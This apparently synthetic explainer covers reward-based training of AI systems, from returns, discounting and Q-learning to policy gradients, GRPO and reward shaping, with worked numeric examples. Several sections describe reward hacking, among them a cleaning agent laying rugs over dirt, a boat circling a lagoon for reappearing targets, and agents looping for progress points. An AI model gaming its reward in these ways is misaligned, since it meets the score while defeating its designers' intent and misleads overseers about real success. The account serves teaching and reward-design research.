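# Reward-based training of AI systems: how points, penalties and repeated simulation shape behaviour

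## Agents, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a method of training AI systems in which the system acts, a program scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The method grew out of the mathematics of optimal control and the psychology of learning. For decades it worked mainly on small problems, because the usual approach kept a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action, and such a table becomes impossibly large when the situations are camera images. Neural networks later replaced the tables. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) dates the public breakthrough to 2015, when the company DeepMind showed that a network could learn to play many Atari video games from raw screen pixels.

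### A robot and a cup

A household robot might be trained to carry a cup from the table to the sink without breaking it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, explains reward-based training with a very similar example.

The agent is the system in training, here the software that decides how the robot moves. The environment is everything the agent acts on: the table, the cup, the floor, a person walking through the kitchen. By convention it also includes the robot's arm, motors and battery, since the software can command the arm but cannot guarantee what the arm does.

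Training proceeds in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of the robot's joints, and chooses an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The environment changes in response, and the next step begins.

An observation usually includes only part of the situation. Bista gives the example of a robot that sees only its current camera image. The robot can capture identical images while moving at different speeds, so the same action can lead to different results, and the agent cannot tell the cases apart. Designers can fix this by adding recent images or a speed reading to the observation.

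Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used a small simulation of a cleaning robot on a floor of 25 squares, with dirt on four squares and a bin on another. The agent's observation is a list of 126 numbers: 100 describe what lies on the squares, 25 mark the robot's position, and one records whether it is carrying dirt. The agent has six actions. It can move in four directions, vacuum to pick up dirt or empty it into the bin, or lay a rug over its current square.

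The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it is the part that training changes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes the observation and outputs either an action or a probability for each possible action. When training ends, the team keeps the policy and installs it in the robot.

An episode is one attempt, from a starting situation to an end. The robot's episode starts with the cup on the table and ends when the cup is in the sink, the cup is broken, or time runs out. Then the program sets up the scene again. Osei's episodes last 40 steps. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars in episodes of 20 to 40 seconds with ten decisions a second, or 200 to 400 steps per episode.

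The reward is the number that the training program assigns to a step or an outcome, such as +10 when the cup stands in the sink. A penalty is a negative reward, such as −2 for knocking the cup against the furniture or −20 for breaking it. Most steps in most tasks earn no reward. Once an episode ends, the agent can earn nothing more. If the episode ends because the cup breaks halfway, the robot takes the penalty and also loses its chance at the 10 points.

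### Adding up the points

A learning algorithm that looked only at the next reward would train a poor robot, since nearly everything useful in this task happens several steps before the points arrive. The algorithm works with the return instead, which is the total of the rewards in an episode, with later ones usually counted for less. For an episode of five steps with rewards r₁ to r₅, the return G is

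G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + γ⁴·r₅

and longer episodes continue the pattern. The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full and the return is a plain sum. With γ = 0 only the first reward counts. The table works through one trip to the sink.

| Step | What happens | Reward | Weight if γ = 0.9 | Reward × weight |
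|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot lifts the cup | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | It crosses the kitchen | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | It knocks the cup on a chair, without damage | −2 | 0.81 | −1.62 |
| 4 | It reaches the sink | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 5 | It sets the cup in the sink | +10 | 0.6561 | 6.561 |

With γ = 1 the return is 1 − 2 + 10 = 9. With γ = 0.9 it is 1 − 1.62 + 6.561 = 5.941.

The choice of γ can decide which behaviour has the higher return. Suppose the designers also give 7 points for leaving the cup on the worktop beside the table, which the robot can do at step 2 and which ends the episode. Without discounting, that episode has a return of 1 + 7 = 8, so the trip to the sink is better, with a return of 9. With the same rewards and γ = 0.9, the worktop episode is better, with a return of 1 + 6.3 = 7.3 against 5.941 for the trip to the sink. If a team finds its robot leaving cups on the worktop,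 the cause may therefore be the rewards or the value of γ.

A common rule of thumb is that a discount factor γ reaches about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps for 0.9, 20 for 0.95 and 100 for 0.99. Osei used 0.95 with episodes of 40 steps, so a reward on the last step carried a weight of about 0.14. The time covered depends on the length of a step. At ten decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.9 covers roughly one second of driving, which is too little for learning to brake early for a red light.

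Discounting also keeps total rewards finite in tasks with no natural end, such as managing the traffic on a computer network. If every point counts in full, one point per step forever adds up to infinity, and an algorithm cannot compare two infinite totals. With γ = 0.9, the same stream of points adds up to exactly 10.

The same policy can produce different returns by chance, since the robot's grip slips on some attempts and holds on others. The learning algorithm is therefore designed to maximize the average return. Many algorithms also learn to estimate the value of a situation, which is the return expected from that point on, and the advantage of an action, which is how much better it turned out than the average expected in that situation.

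### Learning without an answer key

Most image classifiers learn from labelled examples, a method called supervised learning. People label each photograph with the right answer, and the algorithm adjusts the network to bring its output closer to that label. To train the cup robot this way, someone would have to record thousands of kitchen situations and supply the correct motor command for each.

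In reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives a score for what the agent did but no information about what it should have done. A return of 6 does not show whether 9 was possible, or which of the five steps was at fault. Working out which actions helped is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. Dharna and colleagues note that in the video game *Pokémon Red*, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward such as a badge.

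So the agent has to find good actions by trying them. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, to find out what they lead to. Osei used one of the simplest schemes, in which the agent acted entirely at random at the start of training and the share of random actions fell to one in twenty over the first 300 episodes. An agent that explores too little keeps the first passable habit it finds, while too much exploration wastes time and, with a real robot, also breaks objects such as cups.

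An agent's training data also depends on its own policy, unlike a set of labelled photographs, which stays the same however badly the classifier performs. This causes much of the trouble in practice. A robot that never goes near the sink gathers no data about sinks, and each change to the policy changes the data used in the next round of training.

In practice teams mix the two methods. Osei found that random actions seldom produced the whole sequence of walking to the dirt, picking it up, walking to the bin and emptying it. So before training the version of the agent meant to clean properly, Osei recorded 20 episodes of correct cleaning, then drew half of every training batch from them. Language models are trained in a similar order on a far larger scale, first on internet text and then with reinforcement learning.

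### The number and the intention behind it

The designers write the reward as program code or as a procedure for collecting scores. A designer who writes "+10 when the camera over the sink detects a cup" probably also wants the cup unbroken, the table unscratched and the cat unharmed, but the learning algorithm receives only 10 or 0. In Osei's words, an agent optimises "exactly the reward signal it is given, not the intention behind it". Anything the designer cares about but left out of the code has no effect on the return, and training will sacrifice it for points whenever the two conflict.

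Osei deliberately built this gap into the cleaning experiment. The program kept one score for how many squares a cheap sensor did not detect as dirty and another for how much dirt had reached the bin. Training used only the sensor's score, because in real projects the true aim often can't be measured at every step.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when Osei's agent laid rugs over dirt instead of carrying it to the bin. Dharna and colleagues trace it to two overlapping faults: a score that rewards the wrong thing and an environment with a gap the designers overlooked.

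The same process that finds such tricks also finds good ideas. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move on the fifth line in a position where players learn to use only the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Whether a new strategy counts as a discovery or a hack depends on how well the reward matches what people want. In Go the match is close to perfect, because the program is rewarded for winning, which is also what people want it to do.

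### Systems trained this way

Four kinds of system account for much of the current work:

- game players, such as AlphaGo and the programs that have beaten professionals at poker;
- robots, such as the humanoid in Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learned to walk in a simulator running thousands of copies at once, and the four-legged machine that Hughes-Castleberry (2026), in *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs*, describes;
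- simulated drivers, such as those of Sisask and colleagues, one of which learned from 630 years' worth of driving on a digital map of Tartu in Estonia;
- language models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to solve problems in mathematics and to write working code.

### The decisions a training team makes

Few teams get the reward right at the first attempt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the University of Edinburgh, the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme, describes the work as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward. The results can depend heavily on the reward proposed. In one round of an actual run, a language model wrote eight reward programs for the same task, in which a simulated robot has to press a button. The same algorithm then trained a policy on each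 for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89 per cent of its attempts and the worst in none.

Taken in order, the team's decisions are these:

1. What earns points. The team turns its aim into events that a program can detect, such as a cup standing in the sink, and gives each event a number. It may add a shaping reward, extra points for intermediate steps such as lifting the cup, to speed up learning.

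2. What costs points. The team lists the outcomes it does not accept and sets a penalty for each. For an outcome that must almost never happen it can also set a constraint, a stated limit on how often the outcome may occur, and keep that limit apart from the reward.

3. Where the agent practises. Early episodes consist largely of failures, so most teams start in a simulator, where a broken cup costs nothing. Sisask and colleagues give the same reason for cars: learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads.

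4. How the team checks the behaviour. A high return cannot serve as proof of good behaviour, because the return is the very thing that training pushed up. Bista advises teams to record separate measures of the real task and to watch what high-scoring agents actually do. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the people who watched the recordings judged all nine unnatural.

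5. What to change. If the score paid for the wrong thing, the team rewrites the reward. If the agent found a gap in the environment, the team repairs the environment. Then it trains again and repeats the checks, since a new reward can bring a new unwanted strategy with it.

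## How a reward or penalty changes the next attempt

A learning algorithm uses scores to change behaviour, and a very small problem can show all of the arithmetic. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching program in which an agent has to cross a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to a goal in the bottom right. The grid contains two pits and two walls. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it was.

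The agent receives +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit, and −0.1 for every other step. The episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into a pit. The small penalty per step makes short routes to the goal score higher than long ones. The shortest route takes eight steps, with −0.1 for each of the first seven and +10 for the last, for a total of 9.3.

### A table of action values

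Jueng's agent learns by Q-learning, a method from around 1990 that keeps one number for every combination of square and action. Here that makes 100 numbers. Each is an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes that action in that square and chooses the best actions afterwards. All of them start at 0. After every step, the algorithm corrects the number for the action just taken:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next square − old value)

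The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much of the error each correction removes. Jueng's program uses a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor, γ, of 0.95. The "best value in the next square" is the highest of the four numbers for the square where the agent landed, or 0 if the episode is over. The whole bracket measures how far the old estimate was from the result of the latest step.

Suppose the agent wanders about and happens to step into the goal for the first time. The value of that action was 0, and it becomes

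0 + 0.3 × (10 + 0.95 × 0 − 0) = 3.0

The first fall into a pit works the same way with the sign reversed:

0 + 0.3 × (−10 + 0.95 × 0 − 0) = −3.0

The agent normally takes the action with the highest value in its square. In the square beside the pit, the move into the pit now has a value of −3.0 and the other three actions are still close to 0, so after a single fall the agent does not choose that move again, except when it moves at random.

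The first arrival at the goal raises the move's value only to 3.0 because the learning rate moves the estimate 30 per cent of the way to 10. A second arrival by the same move raises it to 5.1, a third to 6.57 and a tenth to 9.72. In this grid the same move always has the same result, so a higher learning rate would do no harm. Where results vary by chance, small corrections prevent one lucky attempt from having too much effect on the estimate.

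### How value spreads back from the goal

Most squares are not next to the goal, and the moves that matter early in the route earn only −0.1. They get their value from the squares they lead to. Suppose that in a later episode the agent steps into the square beside the goal, from a side it has not tried before. The step costs 0.1, but the best action in the new square already has a value of 3.0:

0 + 0.3 × (−0.1 + 0.95 × 3.0 − 0) = 0.825

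A step that earned a penalty now has a positive value, so the agent will tend to repeat it. In each following episode, the same change happens one square further back toward the start. Jueng reports that students find this backward movement the most confusing part of Q-learning. The table shows what happens to the last three moves if the agent takes the same eight steps in every episode.

| After episode | Last move, into the goal | Second-last move | Third-last move |
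|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 6.57 | 1.99 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 7.60 | 3.23 | 0.65 |
| Very many | 10.00 | 9.40 | 8.83 |

The value of the second-to-last move reaches 0.80 rather than 0.825 because the first episode left it slightly below zero. On this route, the goal cannot affect the value of the first of the eight moves until the eighth episode.

The bottom row follows from the update rule. Values stop changing when each one equals the reward for the step plus 0.95 times the best value in the next square. The last move is therefore worth 10, and the one before it is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.4. Repeating the calculation gives 8.83, 8.29, 7.77, 7.29, 6.82 and finally 6.38 for the first move, which is the best achievable value at the start. This is lower than the undiscounted total of 9.3 because the 10 points arrive seven steps after the first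 move, which reduces them to 10 × 0.95⁷ = 6.98. The seven step penalties, also discounted, subtract another 0.60.

Jueng checked that training finds these values. After 50,000 episodes, the agent's preferred action was one of the best available in 98.5 per cent of the squares, averaged over ten runs. The remaining mistakes were in squares the agent seldom visited, where the table had received few corrections. With the discount factor set to 0, training never solved the task, because no value then passes back from the goal and only moves directly into it look worthwhile.

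### Adjusting probabilities in a neural network

For large neural networks, developers mostly use policy-gradient methods, which skip the table and adjust the policy itself. The agent draws its action at random according to the probabilities that the network gives. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative one. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the rule step by step. For one action it comes to

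change in the weights = step size × advantage × direction that makes the action more likely

The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The gradient of the logarithm of an action's probability gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. Standard software computes this gradient automatically.

For example, a chair stands in the way of the cup robot from the kitchen. The robot's policy is to pass the chair on the left with probability 50 per cent, pass it on the right with probability 30 per cent and stop with probability 20 per cent. For simplicity, the policy consists of three numbers, one per action, and each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its number. The rule then adds advantage × (1 − p) to the number of the action taken, where p is that action's probability. It subtracts advantage × p from the number of each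 other action, where p is now the probability of the action being adjusted. The table shows the result of one update with a step size of 1 after the robot passes on the left.

| Action | Before | After an advantage of +1 | After an advantage of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left (taken) | 50% | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Pass on the right | 30% | 18.4% | 42.5% |
| Stop | 20% | 13.5% | 25.6% |

The probabilities of the possible actions have to add up to 100 per cent, so lowering one raises the others. A penalty for passing on the left makes both passing on the right and stopping more likely, although the algorithm has no evidence about either.

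Rewarding one good action can also make other good actions less likely. Suppose that both ways round the chair are good and the robot happens to try only the left. Rewarding that success reduces the probability of passing on the right. *F-GRPO* (2026) finds that, in language models, training can raise the total probability of correct answers while reducing the probability of those the model did not happen to produce.

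A real network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update made in one kitchen also changes behaviour in kitchens that look similar. This helps the agent handle situations it has never encountered, but it also means a penalty can discourage behaviour nobody meant to penalise. The reward is only a multiplier in the update, and the agent does not need to observe it. Whether trained systems come to pursue reward for its own sake is a separate question.

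One unusual batch of attempts could still change the weights too much. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models, describes the usual safeguard, called clipping. The algorithm compares an action's new probability with its probability when the agent took it, and stops adjusting the weights to move it further once the ratio has changed by about 20 per cent.

### A penalty counts against the average

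The update uses the advantage rather than the raw reward, so behaviour can become more likely after a negative score or less likely after a positive one. For example, if the robot usually breaks something in a cluttered kitchen, its average return there might be −3. If it only scrapes the table on one attempt and scores −1, the advantage is −1 − (−3) = +2, and the algorithm makes the actions of that attempt more likely. In a tidy kitchen where the average is +8, an attempt that scores +5 has an advantage of −3, so its actions become less likely.

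A team that gives −1 for scraping the table may see more scraping early in training, as the robot stops breaking cups and starts scraping the table instead. This can be progress. As the robot improves, its average reward rises, and the same −1 begins to discourage scraping. Q-learning produces a similar effect because when every available action has a negative value, the agent takes the least bad one.

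Subtracting the average score makes learning less noisy. If one action scores 90 and another 100, an algorithm that used the raw scores would make whichever action the agent tried more likely, and the agent would come to favour the better one only after many attempts. Subtracting the average of 95 changes the scores to −5 and +5, so the worse action becomes less likely when tried and the better one more likely. Mishra and colleagues show that the subtraction does not bias the result. The action probabilities add up to 1, so the effect of adding a constant to every score cancels out on average.

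The algorithm still needs an estimate of the average. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method, trains a second network to predict it. For language models, Verma puts this second network at about the size of the model itself, which roughly doubles the memory needed. Errors in its predictions also directly affect the updates.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a way to get the average with less computation. The language model answers the same question several times, and the group's average score replaces the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, while many later projects use 8 or 16.

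For example, a model makes four attempts at a problem, and a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, which is +0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The algorithm raises the probability of every word in the correct answer and lowers the probability of every word in the wrong answers by a third as much.

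The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how spread out they are. For this group the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Scores of four attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 and −1.00 |
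| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.58 and −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – | no update |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 0 | no update |

Because all four attempts are at the same question, comparing them accounts for its difficulty. Training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question and strongly discourages a rare failure on an easy one.

*DAPO* (2025), from the company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0. The scores 1, −1, −1 and −1 have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. Subtracting the average leaves only the differences within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of their overall size.

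The model therefore learns nothing from four attempts with equal scores. If every attempt scores 0, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. Four perfect answers also leave the model unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. Even four failures don't change the model, because none scored higher than the others.

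Groups like these are common early in training, when the model fails most hard questions every time, and later, when it solves most easy ones every time. *DAPO* discards questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. This step, the last added in a series of changes, raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 per cent. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the discarded questions include the hard ones from which the model has most to learn, and proposes giving them more attempts so that at least one is more likely to succeed.

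Another remedy is to score something besides the final result. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of four failed attempts to repair a program. Scoring only the result gives all four a 0. If the training program also subtracts points for a destructive command and adds points for running the tests, the four scores differ and the group produces an update even though no attempt succeeded.

### Which action earned the reward

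An attempt that scores 1 may contain thousands of actions, and some of them were probably mistakes. Working out which actions deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem. Q-learning solves it by passing value back from square to square until each action has its own value. The basic group comparison doesn't separate actions in this way. Mishra and colleagues prove that with a single reward at the end and no discounting, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so a polite opening phrase receives as much credit as the sentence containing the key idea.

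Learning still works because the errors tend to cancel over many attempts. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 40 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. The average success rate is 30 per cent, so attempts with a check have an average advantage of +0.1 and attempts without one have −0.1. If a polite phrase appears equally often in good and bad attempts, the attempts containing it have an average advantage of zero. Over enough attempts, the model checks its arithmetic more often, and the phrase stays about as common as before.

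The longer the task, the more attempts this averaging takes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, cites a set-up in which each attempt by a language model to repair software took about 64 rounds of commands and produced about 131,000 tokens, or pieces of words. If the model makes one mistake in the third round and the attempt fails, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the mistake.

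A method called VinePPO gives credit to individual steps of an answer. It stops at points along the answer and has the model finish it several times from each one. If one of three continuations from just before a step succeeds and all three from just after it succeed, the step gets a credit of 1 − 0.33 = +0.67. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle that the model could already solve about a fifth of the time. VinePPO needed fewer rounds of training than the plain group comparison, but extra continuations of this kind made each round roughly five times slower in their experiments.

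### Exploration and rewards out of reach

The update rules change the values or probabilities of actions based only on what happened in actual attempts. An agent that never reaches the goal in Jueng's grid learns nothing about it, so raising the reward there from 10 to 10,000 would have no effect.

Jueng's agent explores by moving at random 30 per cent of the time. It learned the best route within 600 episodes, averaged over ten runs, whether 5, 30 or 100 per cent of its moves were random. The agent that moved entirely at random learned more slowly, but it still learned the route because the Q-learning update always uses the best value in the next square, whatever the agent does there. Random moves are enough in a grid of this size, but they can still fail if an easier reward lies nearer the start, as happened when Jueng rewarded the agent for entering the pits.

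Language models explore by drawing each word at random, so 16 attempts at a question usually give 16 different texts. Training tends to reduce this variety. In early runs of *DAPO*, the answers in some groups became nearly identical. The clip contributes to the problem by holding back unlikely words more than likely ones. With a limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent in one round and needs about 22 rounds to reach 50 per cent, while a word at 90 per cent can rise to almost 100 per cent in one round. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28 per cent, which kept the answers more varied.

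If a model solves a question once in 100 attempts, a group of 8 attempts contains no success 92 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 contains none 53 per cent of the time. The model can still learn from such questions, but slowly. If it never solves the question, larger groups only use more computing power.

Prakash and Buvanesh studied that last case with a route-finding puzzle. A small language model was given a written description of a network with ten branches of ten nodes each and had to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. It never succeeded, and plain training didn't change that. Three methods that should help with rare rewards also failed: finer credit for each step, a bonus for progress, and an objective that favours varied answers. Finer credit failed because it depends on some of the model's continuations succeeding, and none did.

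Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to learn by replacing half of the puzzles with easier ones, networks of five branches of five points, which it could sometimes solve. With the same algorithm, it then learned to solve the large networks too. Easy networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to look at two branches and stop, which is useless on a network with ten branches. Mixing all the difficulties also worked, so a team does not have to know in advance which level is right.

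Partial credit can also get training started if failed attempts earn different amounts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming problems that a model never solved completely. Rewarding the model for each test that a program passed gave the first useful differences between attempts. The training then switched to a reward for passing every test. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose until nearly every problem had at least one correct program among several attempts.

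Differences between scores are not enough to ensure learning. Prakash and Buvanesh also computed the progress bonus using a stronger model that could sometimes solve the large networks. About half of the steps then had a nonzero advantage, yet the trained model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters. More randomness does not make up for the lack of a reachable success either. *POPE* (2026) reports that encouraging randomness in the choice of each word left about the same share of hard problems without a correct answer in eight attempts as ordinary training did.

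A reward curve that is mostly zero can mean that the model has nothing to learn from, or that it is learning from the remaining steps. Verma saw both. In one run, the reward was 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model and every attempt in every group failed. In another, on hard competition mathematics, about 70 per cent of the steps showed no reward. Verma's team had already written the order to stop the run, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps. Verma recommends logging the share of groups in which all scores are equal, and deciding before a run how many steps without a group of differing scores will end it.

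## Choosing what earns points

A team can give points only for the final outcome, or also for progress toward it. For the cup robot, an outcome reward gives +10 when the cup stands in the sink and nothing before that. This matches the team's aim closely, but a robot that starts with random movements will almost never earn the reward, and it learns nothing from a long run of zeros. With a progress reward, such as points for lifting the cup, the robot will earn something in its first few episodes. But it may keep earning these points without ever delivering the cup, for example by repeatedly lifting it and putting it down until time runs out.

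In the computer game NetHack, the player has to find an amulet at the bottom of a dungeon of around 50 levels and carry it back out. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). A program can easily detect a win, but Dharna and colleagues note that agents win far too seldom to learn from a reward for winning alone. Researchers usually train them on the game's score instead.

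Outcome rewards can also describe the outcome badly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which stacking would raise. The arm flipped the block over instead, which also raised that face. A fuller description of the outcome would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

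Even a correct outcome reward does not measure how the agent reached the outcome. A robot that scratches the table while carrying a cup to the sink earns the same 10 points as a careful one. The reward also gives every failure the same score, whether the robot dropped the cup beside the sink or never touched the cup.

### A boat race with reappearing targets

CoastRunners is a video game in which boats race around a course. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives no points for moving along the course, only for hitting targets along it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained with the game's score as the reward. The team had assumed that a high score would go together with finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal set of tests for racing.

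The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circles to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20 per cent higher than human players on average, and higher than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way.

Circling kept earning points because the targets reappeared. Suppose, in an invented example, that the course has 60 targets worth one point each and takes two minutes to complete. A boat that hits every target and finishes gets 60 points. If one circle in the lagoon takes five seconds and hits three targets, a boat can circle 24 times in two minutes and get 72 points, 20 per cent more. If each target gave points only once, the lagoon would be worth 3 points and the agent would have to move on to earn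 more.

A bonus for finishing would not by itself stop the circling. With a limit of ten minutes and no discounting, the agent could circle for eight minutes, earn 288 points, and then complete the course and collect the bonus. OpenAI suggested adding a little human feedback, inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, or training the agent to imitate human players, most of whom try to finish. It also warned that an inferred reward could carry errors over from one game to the next. For example, an agent trained on games where leaving the road does little harm might leave it too readily where doing so is more harmful.

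Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon. The same reward can be safe on one map and exploitable on another, so a team has to examine the reward and the environment together. For everything that earns points, the team can ask whether the agent can earn those points again and how long that takes. Asking this would also have exposed a flaw in a StarCraft II task, where agents let their enemies' shields regrow in order to earn points for damaging them again.

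### Scores and new sights in longer games

In the NetHack Challenge of 2021, teams could enter trained agents or hand-written programs. The organisers ranked the entries by number of wins and then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking.

A player's score in NetHack usually rises with good play, but it does not measure progress toward a win. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, while the average human win scores 6.98 million, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) explains that early in the game, the score comes mostly from killing monsters and descending levels.

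The player's character rotated from game to game, and some characters, such as the tourist and the healer, are much weaker than others. The median score depended heavily on how these weak characters did. Some agents therefore stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. A player who does not explore finds little food, which Hambro and colleagues think helps explain why so many agents starved. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, only just above beginner level.

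The score favoured staying on early levels and killing monsters repeatedly, whether or not agents learned to do so. Dharna and colleagues present this as reward hacking by agents that learned the strategy, but people may have chosen it in some entries. Programmers wrote the three best entries by hand, and Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to the top levels intentional.

Researchers still use the score as a training reward but no longer rely on it to judge the result. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) rewards its agents for increases in the score and reports a separate measure of progress toward winning.

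A different kind of progress reward gives points for exploring. When the programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*, he first rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar screens. At each step, the program compared the current screen with a collection of reduced screen images. If no stored image was close enough, it gave the agent points and added the new screen to the collection.

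At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. It then stopped in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and people walking about kept combining into screens that the program counted as new. Staying there earned points more easily than walking to the next town. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ from the stored ones to count as new. The animations then stopped earning points, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

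The reward measured differences between images, but Whidden wanted the agent to reach new places. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that observed a list of objects instead of pixels would have avoided this problem, though it might have found another source of endless novelty in the list.

Later agents got much further. The one in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis, Whidden and colleagues, 2025) plays the first several hours of the game, including the first badge, but the experiments still exposed weaknesses in the progress rewards. *PokeRL* (2026) reports that some agents exploited such rewards by moving in loops, while others pressed one button repeatedly or wandered around a small area.

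### Extra points that cancel out

Researchers had run into the looping problem much earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning points on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal.

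Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with four squares in a row and a goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 point for each move, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 points for each move right from one square to the next, but not for the final move into the goal. A move right between squares then earns a net 2 points, while a move left still loses 1. The agent can therefore gain 1 point by stepping right and back, and can repeat this indefinitely.

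The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each situation s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Without discounting, this is simply the rise or fall in potential. If the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move right adds 3 points and a move left takes 3 away. The goal has a potential of 0, so the last move earns 100 − 9 = 91.

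| Route, starting from the first square | Ordinary reward | With +3 for each move right between squares | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step right and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| Ten times right and back, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 77 |

An agent can raise its return under the simple bonus by delaying the goal. Using potentials instead gives each complete route the return it had under the ordinary reward, so going straight to the goal is best again.

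Discounting can hide the fault in the simple bonus. With γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and the direct route about 103, so the agent should still go to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the endless stepping is worth about 501 and the direct route about 106. A team that raises γ to make its agent plan further ahead can therefore make a harmless bonus exploitable.

Potentials work for any discount factor because the terms cancel. The table shows a three-step episode through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃.

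| Step | Extra reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

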